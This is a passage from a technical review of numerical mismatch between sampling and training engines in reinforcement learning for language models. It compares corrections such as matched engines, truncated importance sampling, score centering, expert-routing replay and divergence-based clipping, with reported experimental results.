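which is $\beta$ times the average amount clipped off. If $\beta$ is 0.1, $\tau$ is 10 and 5 per cent of answers have a log-ratio of 30, the change is $0.1\times0.05\times20=0.1$, as much as ten percentage points of success rate. Collecting more answers does not reduce it, because the objective itself has changed.

Less clipping makes the estimate noisier, and Tang, Chen and He derive the clipping threshold that minimises their bound on the total error. For 4,096 prompts with 16 answers each and 95 per cent confidence, their rule clips about the most extreme 6 per cent of log-ratios, and it clips less when the sample is larger.

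The bound applies to the objective's value, not its gradient. Even with $k_1$ in the reward, clipping makes the update a slightly inexact gradient of the clipped objective. Putting $k_1$ in the reward omits a gradient term that averages to zero over all answers. After clipping, that term includes only answers whose log-ratios are within the limits, so its average is generally no longer zero.

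## Experiments that remove the numerical gap between sampling and training

Several groups have tested whether the training–inference mismatch, which is small for most tokens, is harmless noise. They built sampling and training engines that compute identical probabilities, changed the number format, or made the mismatch larger on purpose.

### Where the mismatch comes from

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the sum. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in a 4-bit format that can represent 2 and 3 but nothing in between. Adding 0.5 to 0.5 and then adding 2 gives 3. Adding 0.5 to 2 first gives 2.5, which rounds to 2, and adding the other 0.5 gives 2 again. The 16-bit formats common in training have much smaller gaps between representable numbers, but a language model does billions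 of additions for every token.

The two engines use different kernels, the low-level programs that compute these sums on a graphics processor. An inference engine generates one token at a time, while a training engine processes a whole answer at once. Even a single kernel can give different results for the same text, because it splits long sums into pieces whose size may depend on how many answers are in the batch. Splitting a model across several processors divides the sums further, and the two engines usually split it differently. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the engines also use different, though mathematically equivalent, algorithms for Gated DeltaNet, a type of layer that keeps a running summary of the text. Individual outputs differed by as much as 0.25.

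Some developers also deliberately add mismatch to speed up generation, which takes a large share of the training time. They run the inference engine in an 8-bit format such as FP8, or store its intermediate results for earlier tokens (the KV cache) in 4 bits, while the training engine stays at 16 bits.

Some causes of the gap are unrelated to rounding. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that converting an answer to text and back can produce different tokens. An engine that samples only from the most likely tokens may also report probabilities from a distribution other than the one it sampled from. Developers can remove both errors completely by passing the original token IDs to the training engine and reporting probabilities from the distribution used for sampling.

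The size of the numerical mismatch depends on the type of model. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found only small, bounded differences in a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model most differences were also small, but a few were very large, partly because the engines selected different experts. They write the mismatch factor of a token as

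$$k_t=\frac{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=p_t+(1-p_t)\,e^{\varepsilon_t}$$

where $p_t$ is the training engine's probability for the token and $\varepsilon_t$ is the difference between the engines in log-odds. If the training engine gives a token twice the odds that the inference engine does, $k_t$ is 1.9 for a token with $p_t=0.1$ but only 1.01 for one with $p_t=0.99$. The same numerical disagreement therefore has much more effect on tokens about which the model is unsure.

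### Training with matched engines

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* describes VeXact, an inference engine whose token probabilities match those of the FSDP training engine bit for bit. VeXact runs the same model code as the training engine, and its kernels are batch-invariant, meaning they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

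The first experiment compared VeXact with vLLM, an ordinary inference engine, using REINFORCE with a single update per batch so that neither staleness nor clipping could affect the result. It trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, on maths problems with answers of up to 20,480 tokens. With vLLM, the model improved until about step 280 and then got worse. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its validation reward, measured on AIME 2024 problems, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model kept improving and reached 0.753 in training and 0.534 in validation. Qwen3-1.7B, a dense model, was also much more stable with VeXact.

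Because the engine was the only difference between the runs, this is strong evidence that mismatch can ruin training even without staleness or a faulty reward. It does not show how many other collapses have the same cause. Replacing the engine also removes every numerical difference at once, so the comparison does not show whether a small average bias or a few extreme tokens caused the collapse.

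A single pair of runs could differ by chance. The VeXact study reports no repeats for the 30-billion-parameter model, but it repeated a GRPO comparison with three random seeds, a second set of maths problems and a small Llama model. VeXact was the more stable engine each time.

All these runs used maths problems, and the repeated ones used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Results from such small models may overstate the risk for larger dense models. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger mismatch in a 1.7-billion-parameter model than in a 4-billion-parameter one when both generated text in FP8. Conversely, maths problems may understate the risk for programming and agentic tasks, which can produce much longer texts, where small differences add up over more tokens. Neither possibility has been tested with matched engines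 in experiments comparable to the VeXact runs.

Matched engines are slower. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports that an early matched system for Qwen3-1.7B ran 2.4 times slower than the unmatched one. Jiang's later system, IsoExec, matches vLLM to the Megatron training engine and increased the time per step by 25 per cent on a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Jiang saw no meaningful improvement in reward from matching over 50 steps. This does not contradict the VeXact result, because the 30-billion-parameter model in that experiment was also still improving at step 50 with the ordinary engine.

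### Recomputed and passed-through probabilities

PPO and GRPO need the old policy's probability for each token. The training engine can recompute this probability from the old weights, which gives the ordinary PPO ratio. Alternatively, the inference engine can pass along the probability it used to sample the token. The resulting full token ratio also includes the numerical mismatch between the two engines.

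In the VeXact study's GRPO runs, which trained Qwen3-1.7B with four updates per batch, neither recomputation nor pass-through prevented the training reward from declining with vLLM. With recomputation, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. With pass-through, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. With VeXact, where the two methods are identical, it stayed around 0.93.

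Developers often track the KL divergence between the current and old policies as a warning sign, but in the recomputation run it stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps while the reward fell. Recomputation takes both policies' probabilities from the training engine, so this KL divergence cannot detect a disagreement with the inference engine. The contributions to the loss were already distorted during those steps, and they shifted more for tokens with negative advantages than for tokens with positive ones.

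The failure of pass-through is harder to explain because its ratio has the correct denominator. The VeXact study attributes the failure to the gradient, which still comes from the training engine. An update can make a token more likely in that engine without making it more likely in the inference engine, which generates the next batch.

To test this explanation, the study recomputed the log-probabilities of earlier answers after updates to Qwen3-1.7B. Over the first 10 steps of training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 17.3 per cent of tokens moved against their advantage, as when a token in a better-than-average answer became less likely. With VeXact, every token moved in the right direction. This is surprising, because all tokens share the same weights, so even an exact gradient can move some of them the wrong way. The engines differed greatly, but 10 steps cannot establish that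 these wrong moves caused the later decline.

Clipping may also have contributed. Liang and colleagues note that clipping the full ratio treats the mismatch as policy change. With a limit of 1.2, a token with a mismatch factor of 1.25 and a positive advantage gets no gradient even before the first update. Jiang cites a case from the company Fireworks in which clipping discarded about 45 per cent of the tokens in a GLM-5.2 run and the reward collapsed around step 20. With matched engines, no tokens were clipped and the run remained stable.

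### Truncated importance sampling

Yao and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling in August 2025 as a correction that leaves both engines unchanged. It multiplies each token's GRPO gradient by the mismatch factor, up to a maximum $C$. Writing $w_t=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ for the staleness factor, the gradient for one token is

$$\min(k_t,\,C)\;\nabla_\theta\min\big(w_tA,\;\operatorname{clip}(w_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

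Suppose the training engine gives a token a probability of 0.03 and the inference engine gives it 0.01. The exact correction factor is 3, but a cap of $C=2$ reduces the token's weight to 2. When the factor is below the cap, the correction for that token is exact. The clip applies only to the staleness factor, so mismatch between the engines cannot push a token past the clipping limit.

The cap introduces some bias, but the exact factor can be too noisy to use. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues found that $e^{\varepsilon_t}$ averaged about 7, while its square averaged 9.2 million. A few tokens can then dominate the update. Yu and colleagues propose a cap of $1+\lambda(1-p_t)$, which is tighter for tokens that are more probable under the model. This cap gave the best average score on five maths tests for all three mixture-of-experts models they trained.

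The VeXact study used its matched engine as a reference for judging such corrections. It tested dropping whole answers with a large total mismatch, using a threshold of 0.001, both with and without truncation at $C=2$. The combination followed the VeXact reward curve most closely. Filtering on the mismatch alone worked better than filtering on the full ratio, which also includes changes in the policy itself.

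These tests do not isolate the benefit of truncation. The runs with filtering alone clipped the full ratio, whereas the combined runs clipped only the staleness factor and applied the truncated mismatch factor separately. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from excluding the mismatch factor from the clipped ratio.

### Changing the number format

A simpler way to reduce the mismatch is to round less. Most training uses BF16, a 16-bit format with 8 bits for a number's range and 7 for its precision. The older FP16 format has 5 bits for range and 10 for precision. The next number above 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16, so the spacing just above 1 is eight times smaller in FP16. But FP16 has a much narrower range, so very small gradients can round to zero. Training software avoids this by multiplying the loss by a large number, then dividing the gradients by the same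 number before the update.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, switched both the sampling and training engines from BF16 to FP16. This brought the two engines' probabilities much closer together, and training became more stable and reached higher rewards with several algorithms and model families. These gains do not seem to come from FP16 making the model better at answering questions, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored nearly the same on AIME 2024 in both formats before any reinforcement learning (29.9 per cent in BF16 and 30.9 per cent in FP16).

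Higher precision does not always prevent collapse, though. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base in FP16, and the model collapsed much as it had in BF16.

Lower precision can also work if both engines use it. In NVIDIA's training runs with Llama 3 8B, validation accuracy was 0.616 with BF16 throughout, 0.586 with FP8 for generation only, and 0.613 with FP8 for both generation and training. Using FP8 for training too recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, so the difference between the engines seems to have mattered more than the precision. End-to-end FP8 also processed over 15 per cent more tokens per second than BF16.

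### Whether the mismatch grows during training

Zhang and colleagues found that the mismatch depends on the size of the updates, so it is not only a property of the software. They made one update per batch, which ruled out staleness as a cause. At the default learning rate, which sets the size of each update, validation accuracy collapsed around step 300 as the mismatch rose. At a tenth of that rate, the mismatch stayed low. They suspect that late in training the weights reach regions where small rounding differences have larger effects on the output.

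Because training at the low learning rate from the start would be slow, Zhang and colleagues start at the full rate and halve it at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. They choose the interval based on when answer length suddenly increases. In the 4-billion-parameter model, answers grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 110. Halving the rate every 204 steps prevented the collapse, while halving it every 250 steps only delayed it. Of the importance-sampling corrections they tested at a constant rate, only token-level truncation prevented the collapse, and adding the schedule improved accuracy further.

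The mismatch measure compares the log-probabilities of complete answers, so longer answers can raise it even if the difference per token stays the same. Length is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the answers lengthened almost 200 steps before the collapse. Since the mismatch rose at the same time as the collapse, it is also unclear how much the mismatch caused the collapse and how much the failing policy increased the mismatch.

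Li, Zhou and Lan reached the opposite result. They separated mismatch from staleness by having the training engine recompute each token's probability with the weights that had generated it. With FP8 generation, the mismatch stayed at about 0.02 in log-probability per token. When the inference engine kept its initial weights, the staleness grew by two orders of magnitude. But these runs trained models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters for only 40 steps, on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. The mismatch could be nearly constant early in training and grow later, as Zhang and colleagues observed.

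A constant mismatch can still cause increasing damage. Marek and Ryabinin trace this to a part of the update that they call drift. With $h=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$, the average update for a token after a given prefix is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[R\,h]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[h]}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}_\mu(R,h)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The covariance measures which tokens lead to higher rewards. The drift depends only on the average reward and is zero on-policy because $h$ then averages to zero.

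Suppose every answer gets a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The inference engine samples "a" with probability 0.52, and the training engine computes 0.50 for it. On average, the update raises the probability of "a" in the training engine. The new weights then go to the inference engine, which again gives "a" a slightly higher probability than the training engine does, and the process repeats. Training on samples from a fixed model would stop raising the probability once the two agreed, but here every update also changes the inference engine's probability.

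Subtracting the group's mean reward reduces drift but doesn't remove it, because prefixes that usually lead to a correct answer still have a positive average advantage. Marek and Ryabinin remove the remaining drift by subtracting $\mathbb{E}_\mu[h]$ from $h$, a method they call score centering. They estimate this average from the inference engine's probabilities for its 128 most likely tokens.

One experiment tested the effect of mismatch size by adding fixed random offsets to the inference engine's copy of the weights. Training with truncated importance sampling was stable with the smallest offsets, but collapsed around step 180 with medium ones and around step 40 with the largest. Training with score centering was stable even with the largest offsets. Collapse came sooner with larger offsets, which is good evidence that mismatch caused it, although the offsets were artificial.

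Another of Marek and Ryabinin's results seems to conflict with the VeXact study. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base stably for 800 steps with an FP8 inference engine and no correction, whereas the VeXact study's run with ordinary vLLM began to decline after step 280. Answer length may explain the disagreement, since Marek and Ryabinin used short answers and the VeXact study allowed up to 20,480 tokens, but other settings also differed. When Marek and Ryabinin also stored the KV cache in 4 bits, the uncorrected run collapsed within 200 steps.

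Li, Zhou and Lan found that the best correction depends on the source of the gap. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown after 40 steps. On-policy training reached 46.5 per cent.

| Correction | FP8 generation | Stale weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |

The numerical mismatch mainly caused drift, so score centering alone was enough to handle it. Staleness grows with every update, so the rewards and probabilities in the covariance term also become outdated. Importance ratios correct part of that error.

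### Whose reward should rise

When the training and inference engines compute different probabilities, the same weights define two policies with different expected rewards. Importance sampling corrects the gradient of the training policy's expected reward, $J(\pi)$, but users receive answers from the inference engine. The best weights for one engine may not be the best for the other, a problem Qi and colleagues call the deployment gap.

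Liang and colleagues argue that training should raise the inference policy's reward, $J(\mu)$. They split its change over update $k$ into three terms. With $d_k=J(\mu_k)-J(\pi_k)$ for the gap between the two policies before the update and $d_{k+1}$ for the gap after it, the change in the inference policy's reward is

$$d_{k+1}+\big(J(\pi_{k+1})-J(\pi_k)\big)-d_k$$

The middle term is the training policy's gain.

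Suppose an update raises the training policy's success rate from 0.51 to 0.53 but lowers the rate of the inference policy, which writes the answers, from 0.50 to 0.49. The three terms are $-0.04$, $+0.02$ and $+0.01$, and their sum, $-0.01$, is the change in the inference policy's success rate.

Liang and colleagues' method handles the last two terms together, using truncated importance sampling to propose an update. It then loads the new weights into the inference engine, samples answers to validation problems and compares the two engines' probabilities for those answers. If the training engine assigns the better answers clearly more probability than the inference engine, the gain may not carry over to the inference engine, so the method restores the previous weights. Liang and colleagues do not claim that this test guarantees improvement.

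They trained two models on maths problems with FP8 generation. The table shows average accuracy on five maths tests.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---:|---:|
| GRPO | 50.9 | 64.4 |
| Masking extreme ratios | 51.7 | 63.4 |
| Learning-rate decay | 52.2 | 65.7 |
| Two-step method | 54.0 | 66.7 |

The two-step method was also the only one that stayed stable to the end of training. On the larger model, truncated importance sampling alone scored 65.4, and the acceptance test alone scored 62.8, below ordinary GRPO. Rejecting 67 per cent of updates at random did not prevent collapse, even though the acceptance test rejected fewer, 53.5 per cent. The choice of which updates to reject therefore mattered, at least for this model.

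Choosing $J(\mu)$ as the goal also changes what counts as an error in the gradient. The exact gradient of $J(\pi)$ needs the whole-answer ratio, but the gradient of $J(\mu)$ needs no ratio, because the answers already come from the right policy:

$$\nabla J(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[R\,\nabla\log\mu(y\mid x)\big]$$

Inference engines cannot compute $\nabla\log\mu$, so the training engine computes $\nabla\log\pi$ instead. In *Sampler Replay*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) improve this substitute by recording the inference engine's intermediate values and inserting them into the training engine's calculation. They prove that inserting only the final scores for each token in the vocabulary gives the same gradient as score centering.

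A test with artificial offsets to the weights made it possible to compute the inference policy's true gradient and compare each estimate with it by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction. In the model's first layer, the similarity was 0.76 with all the recorded values, 0.49 with only the final scores, and 0.37 for score centering with truncated importance sampling.

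They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, using 8-bit weights and a 4-bit KV cache for generation. After 600 steps, the model solved 55.9 per cent of validation puzzles, compared with 45.6 per cent with score centering. The version that reached 55.9 per cent also gave less weight to tokens for which the engines' intermediate values differed most. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, it only matched score centering.

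When the inference engine received new weights only every 64 steps, training failed without the extra token weighting, even with the recorded values inserted. Those values came from weights that were up to 63 updates old, and improving that old policy is a poor substitute for improving the one that developers will deploy.

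## Experiments that remove parts of the surrogate one at a time

Matched engines remove one source of error without changing the loss. Zheng and colleagues instead kept ordinary engines and removed parts of the loss to see which ones training depends on.

### Removing the mismatch correction

Their baseline, MiniRL, stays close to the surrogate's gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}M_t\;\operatorname{sg}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}\Big]\,A\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

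The software treats the ratio inside $\operatorname{sg}$ as a constant and differentiates only the log-probability. The advantage $A$ is the reward minus the group mean. The mask $M_t$ implements clipping and is 0 if $A$ is positive and the staleness factor is above 1.27, or if $A$ is negative and the factor is below 0.8. Otherwise it is 1. Zheng and colleagues also capped the full ratio at 5.

Zheng and colleagues trained a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model. They ran the inference engine in FP8 and the training engine in BF16 to make the mismatch between them large. Each update used 1,024 answers, 16 for each of 64 problems. The test set had 90 competition problems with 32 answers each. One update took five to six GPU-hours, and the whole study took hundreds of thousands. They report no repeated runs.

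When MiniRL makes one update per batch, it clips nothing and its ratio corrects only the mismatch. The full loss gave the best scores and the most stable training. Dividing the loss by answer length, which changes the objective, lowered scores but did not make training collapse. Removing the ratio made training collapse quickly and entropy drop sharply. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

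The collapse is strong evidence that this run needed the correction, because nothing else in the loss changed. But not every run needs it, since Marek and Ryabinin's run with FP8 generation and short answers was stable without it.

### Expert routing and its replay

In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small network called a router gives every expert a score for the current token. The layer runs the experts with the highest scores, turns those scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the experts' outputs. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 such layers and runs 8 of 128 experts in each. If the eighth and ninth experts score 1.3001 and 1.2999, a rounding difference of 0.0003 can swap their order, so that a different expert runs and the layer's output may change by far more than the rounding error.

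Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often the training and inference engines choose different experts for the same token. They generated about 20 million tokens with the inference engine and passed the same text through the training engine. About 10 per cent of the routers chose different experts, and 94 per cent of tokens had a different choice in at least one layer.

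Routing replay fixes the choice of experts in advance. In a training step with several updates per batch, the inference engine generates the answers, the training engine recomputes their probabilities with the old weights, and then it computes the gradients for each update. Vanilla routing replay, or R2, records the experts chosen during the recomputation and reuses them in the updates. Rollout routing replay, or R3, records the experts chosen during generation and reuses them in both the recomputation and the updates. Both methods still weight the experts using the router's current scores, so the router continues to learn.

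R2 prevents updates from changing which experts are used, which reduces only the staleness factor. R3 reduces both the staleness and mismatch factors. In a test by Ma and colleagues, R3 cut the number of tokens whose probability differed more than twofold between engines from about 250 per million to 6.

Replay also changes the policy that the loss optimises. Without it, the training policy uses the experts its router would choose now. With replay, it uses experts chosen earlier, sometimes by the other engine. Zheng and colleagues compare the two methods on this point:

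| Method | First update on a batch | Later updates |
|---|---|---|
| R2 | policy unchanged | policy altered |
| R3 | policy altered | policy altered |

R2 does not alter the first update because the weights have not changed since the recomputation. It therefore has no effect when there is only one update per batch.

*Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) analyzes how this affects the gradient. Suppose the inference engine used experts 3 and 5 for a token, but the training engine's router would now choose 3 and 8. Under R3, expert 5 gets a gradient from the token, while expert 8 gets no direct gradient from it in that layer. The paper proves that the resulting bias can be non-zero but does not show that it is large.

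Whether this counts as a bias depends on which policy's reward training should raise. Jin and colleagues measure it against the training engine's own routing. If the goal is to raise the inference policy's reward, as Liang and colleagues argue, then R3 is a correction on the first update, because experts 3 and 5 generated the answer. This argument is weaker on later updates, because the inference engine might route to other experts if it had the new weights. *PR2* (2026) tries to address this by training a predictor of the updated model's routes and replaying the predicted routes.

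### Several updates per batch

Zheng and colleagues then split larger batches into 2, 4 or 8 updates of 1,024 answers each. With 2 or 4 updates, this model's training collapsed early when they used clipping without replay or R2 without clipping, and its best score before the collapse was lower than when they used both.

Of the two forms of replay, R2 did better with 2 updates per batch, and R3 did better with 4 and 8, where R2 could not keep training stable. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the harm R3 does by altering the policy outweighs its benefit when the data are fresh, but not when they are stale. They did not test this explanation separately, but it is consistent with the fact that R2 leaves the policy unaltered in half of the updates when there are 2 per batch and in only an eighth when there are 8.

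Jin and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Qwen3-30B-A3B, again with FP8 generation and BF16 training. They also tested their own method, which leaves routing unchanged and, among answers of similar length, drops the 8 per cent whose use of experts differs most between the engines. The table gives the best accuracy on AIME 2025 during each run. In the last column, generation and training ran asynchronously.

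| Method | 1 update | 4 updates | 16 updates | Asynchronous |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GRPO | 65.2 | 50.8 | 40.0 | 50.7 |
| GRPO with R3 | 65.4 | 57.9 | 48.7 | 53.1 |
| GRPO with truncated importance sampling | 71.3 | 60.3 | 62.9 | 54.8 |
| Truncation and dropped answers | 72.4 | 62.5 | 67.2 | 59.6 |

R3 added almost nothing with one update and 7 to 9 points with more than one, which agrees with Zheng and colleagues. Correcting the probabilities helped more than replaying the routes in every column, but Jin and colleagues did not test the two together. Their figures also overstate the performance of unstable runs, because a run that collapses keeps its best earlier score. The asynchronous GRPO run collapsed after about 100 steps.

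### Whether R3 helps with one update per batch

Ma and colleagues found large gains from R3 in the setting where Zheng and colleagues found none. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and a fine-tuned version of it for up to 180 steps, with one update per batch. The table shows the best average score on four maths tests and, in brackets, the step at which a run collapsed.

| Method | Fine-tuned model | Base model |
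|---|---:|---:|
| GRPO | 62.2 (60) | 61.7 (105) |
| With truncated importance sampling | 66.2 (105) | 69.2 |
| With R3 | 71.8 | 70.7 |
| With both | 70.1 | 69.2 |

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the results conflict because the runs by Ma and colleagues were short and because BF16 generation is a milder test than FP8. A third explanation is that the two studies used different baselines. R3's headline gain of about 9 points is over a loss with no mismatch correction, whereas MiniRL already has one. In the matching comparison, between the second and fourth rows, R3 adds nothing for the base model, as Zheng and colleagues found. It still adds 3.9 points for the fine-tuned model, so the different baselines don't explain the whole conflict.

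The results disagree more sharply about R3 without any correction in the loss. It was the best method in both columns here but collapsed quickly in Zheng and colleagues' experiments. The number format is a plausible reason, though nobody has compared FP8 and BF16 with everything else held fixed. R3 makes the engines use the same experts, but each expert's calculation still differs between engines, and it differs more when one engine runs in FP8. With BF16 generation, R3 reduced the KL divergence between the engines from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 of a dense model.

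In *Relax* (2026), R3 reduced the mismatch, measured as the difference in log-probability, by about 38 per cent on two training systems, but the reward curve was the same with and without it. This would be expected if the runs without R3 were not close to collapse.

*Miles v0.1* (2026) makes R3 optional and warns that its effect may be limited in asynchronous training, which has many other sources of mismatch. Ma and colleagues describe a complication that arises when the weights change partway through an answer. The inference engine normally reprocesses the tokens generated so far with the new weights before continuing. Those tokens then have two sets of routes, one that produced them and one that later tokens build on, and a single training pass cannot replay both.

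When Ma and colleagues froze the router's weights instead of using replay, training of the base model still collapsed at around step 120. A frozen router can still select different experts because its inputs change as the rest of the network trains.

### Limits on ratios and limits on divergence

All the clipping so far depends on a token's ratio. Qi and colleagues argue that this is the wrong quantity for a large vocabulary, because the bounds on the surrogate's error depend on how much probability has moved. Their alternative, DPPO, keeps the direction rule of PPO clipping and replaces the test of size:

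$$M_t=\begin{cases}0&\text{if }A>0,\;r_t>1\text{ and }D_t>\delta\\0&\text{if }A<0,\;r_t<1\text{ and }D_t>\delta\\1&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad D_t=\big|\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)-\mu(y_t\mid s_t)\big|$$

$D_t$ is the total variation when the vocabulary is reduced to two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. It never exceeds the full total variation, and it needs only probabilities that the software already has. A second version uses the KL divergence over the same two outcomes. Tracking the 20 most likely tokens instead gave similar results.

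In one half of their example, the probability of a token in a bad answer falls from 0.99 to 0.80, which ratio clipping allows. In the other half, the probability of a rare token in a good answer rises from 0.0001 to 0.01.

| Change | Ratio | PPO, limits 0.8 and 1.2 | $D_t$ | DPPO, $\delta=0.15$ |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | blocks | 0.0099 | allows |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.808 | allows | 0.19 | blocks |

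Whether DPPO blocks the fall to 0.80 depends on the threshold. Qi and colleagues used 0.15 in their small experiments but 0.2 in most of the large ones, where DPPO would allow the fall too. The KL version, with a limit of 0.05, blocks it because the divergence is about 0.18.

Ratio clipping often blocks useful tokens. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the most frequently clipped tokens included numerals, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Since" and "Thus". To test whether this slows learning, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model without the upper and lower limits on the ratio for tokens with a rollout probability below 0.1, and the model learned much faster. When they removed only the lower limit, the model learned quickly at first, but then its entropy and reward fell. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but brought little gain.

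### A test on problems the model can already solve

To study stability, Qi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a dense model, on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve at least some of the time. A sound method should therefore reach nearly 100 per cent accuracy on them, so the difficulty of the problems can't explain a low score. They trained in BF16 and used each batch, which had 8 answers to each of 64 problems, for four updates.

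The plain surrogate, with full token ratios and no clipping, collapsed, and the gap between the engines grew as it collapsed. Qi and colleagues conclude that a trust region is still needed even with a small learning rate. MiniRL also collapsed. Both versions of DPPO stayed stable and reached almost perfect training reward.

They then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent the collapse under the unclipped loss. It was enough to block updates for tokens that were in worse-than-average answers and had already fallen in probability by 0.5 or more since sampling. At most 0.5 per cent of token updates met this condition. A threshold of 0.8 did not prevent the collapse.

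Blocking the bad updates changed the outcome, which is better evidence than a correlation between those updates and falling reward. It identifies the main cause of collapse in this test, but it does not show that the remaining 99.5 per cent are harmless, because blocking updates early also changes every later policy and therefore which updates occur.

Qi and colleagues suspect that punishing a token the model considers likely damages its knowledge. The loss itself suggests how such a fall could feed on itself. The gradient of $\log\pi$ with respect to the token's own score in the output layer is $1-\pi$, so the downward push on that score is proportional to

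$$\frac{\pi}{\mu}\,(1-\pi)$$

For a token sampled at $\mu=0.9$, the factor $\pi(1-\pi)/\mu$ that scales the gradient on its logit is 0.10 at first and rises to 0.28 by the time its probability $\pi$ has fallen to 0.5. Each update that lowers the probability therefore makes the next one stronger, until the probability drops below one half.

In larger experiments, Qi and colleagues trained four versions of a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts setup and a dense 8-billion-parameter model on about 13,000 maths problems. In all five, DPPO improved faster than GRPO and reached a higher final score. On the base mixture-of-experts model, DPPO without R3 beat the other methods even when they used R3, and adding R3 improved DPPO further. This result complicates Zheng and colleagues' finding that replay is essential for off-policy training, which they established only for ratio clipping.

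### Projection in place of a mask

PPO and DPPO both set a token's gradient to zero once it passes the limit. Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, instead pull the new distribution back to the edge of the trust region and compute the loss from the result. With $\tilde\pi$ for the model's distribution at one position, the projected distribution is

$$\pi(v)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\frac{\eta\log\pi_{\text{old}}(v)+\log\tilde\pi(v)}{\eta+1}\Big)$$

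and the software chooses $\eta$ so that the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ equals the limit. If the distribution is already within the limit, it stays as it is. Suppose the vocabulary had two tokens, the old policy gave each 0.5, and the model now gives one of them 0.9. With a limit of 0.13, $\eta$ is about 1 and the projected probability is about 0.75.

In this two-token case the gradient would still vanish, because moving from 0.9 to 0.95 leaves the projection at 0.75. With more tokens, the distribution can move along the edge of the region, so the loss can still shift probability between tokens. A second term in the loss draws the model's distribution towards the projection. To save memory, the method keeps only the most likely tokens, usually 5 to 10, which together hold 99.999 per cent of the probability.

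When Becker and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, its success rate on held-out maths problems was 64.0 per cent with clipping and 69.1 per cent with projection. Across methods, projection usually improved results by 3 to 10 points in maths and 7 to 18 in programming, though clipping was slightly better in a few comparisons. Projection affected about the same share of tokens as clipping, so the benefit does not come from restricting more of them. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and none was a mixture of experts.

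### The disagreement about truncation

Capping the ratio helped in the experiments of Ma and colleagues and of Jin and colleagues. But in the stability test of Qi and colleagues, training with either capped loss collapsed sooner than training with the same loss uncapped. Comparing the experiments side by side resolves much of this conflict.

| Study | What it capped | Cap | Compared with |
|---|---|---:|---|
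| Ma and colleagues, one update | mismatch | 2 | no correction |
| VeXact study | mismatch | 2 | matched engines |
| Qi and colleagues, stability test | full ratio | 3 | the same ratio, uncapped |
| Zheng and colleagues | full ratio | 5 | no correction |

Only Qi and colleagues compared a capped ratio with an uncapped one. Their result is compatible with those of the other studies, which show that a capped correction can be better than none, or nearly as good as removing the mismatch.

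The VeXact study is the closest match to the stability test. It used the same problem set, the same number of answers per batch and four updates. Its best correction combined the cap with dropping whole answers, so the result can't be attributed to the cap alone. The cap also applied only to the mismatch, so it did not reduce the weight of tokens that training itself had made more likely.

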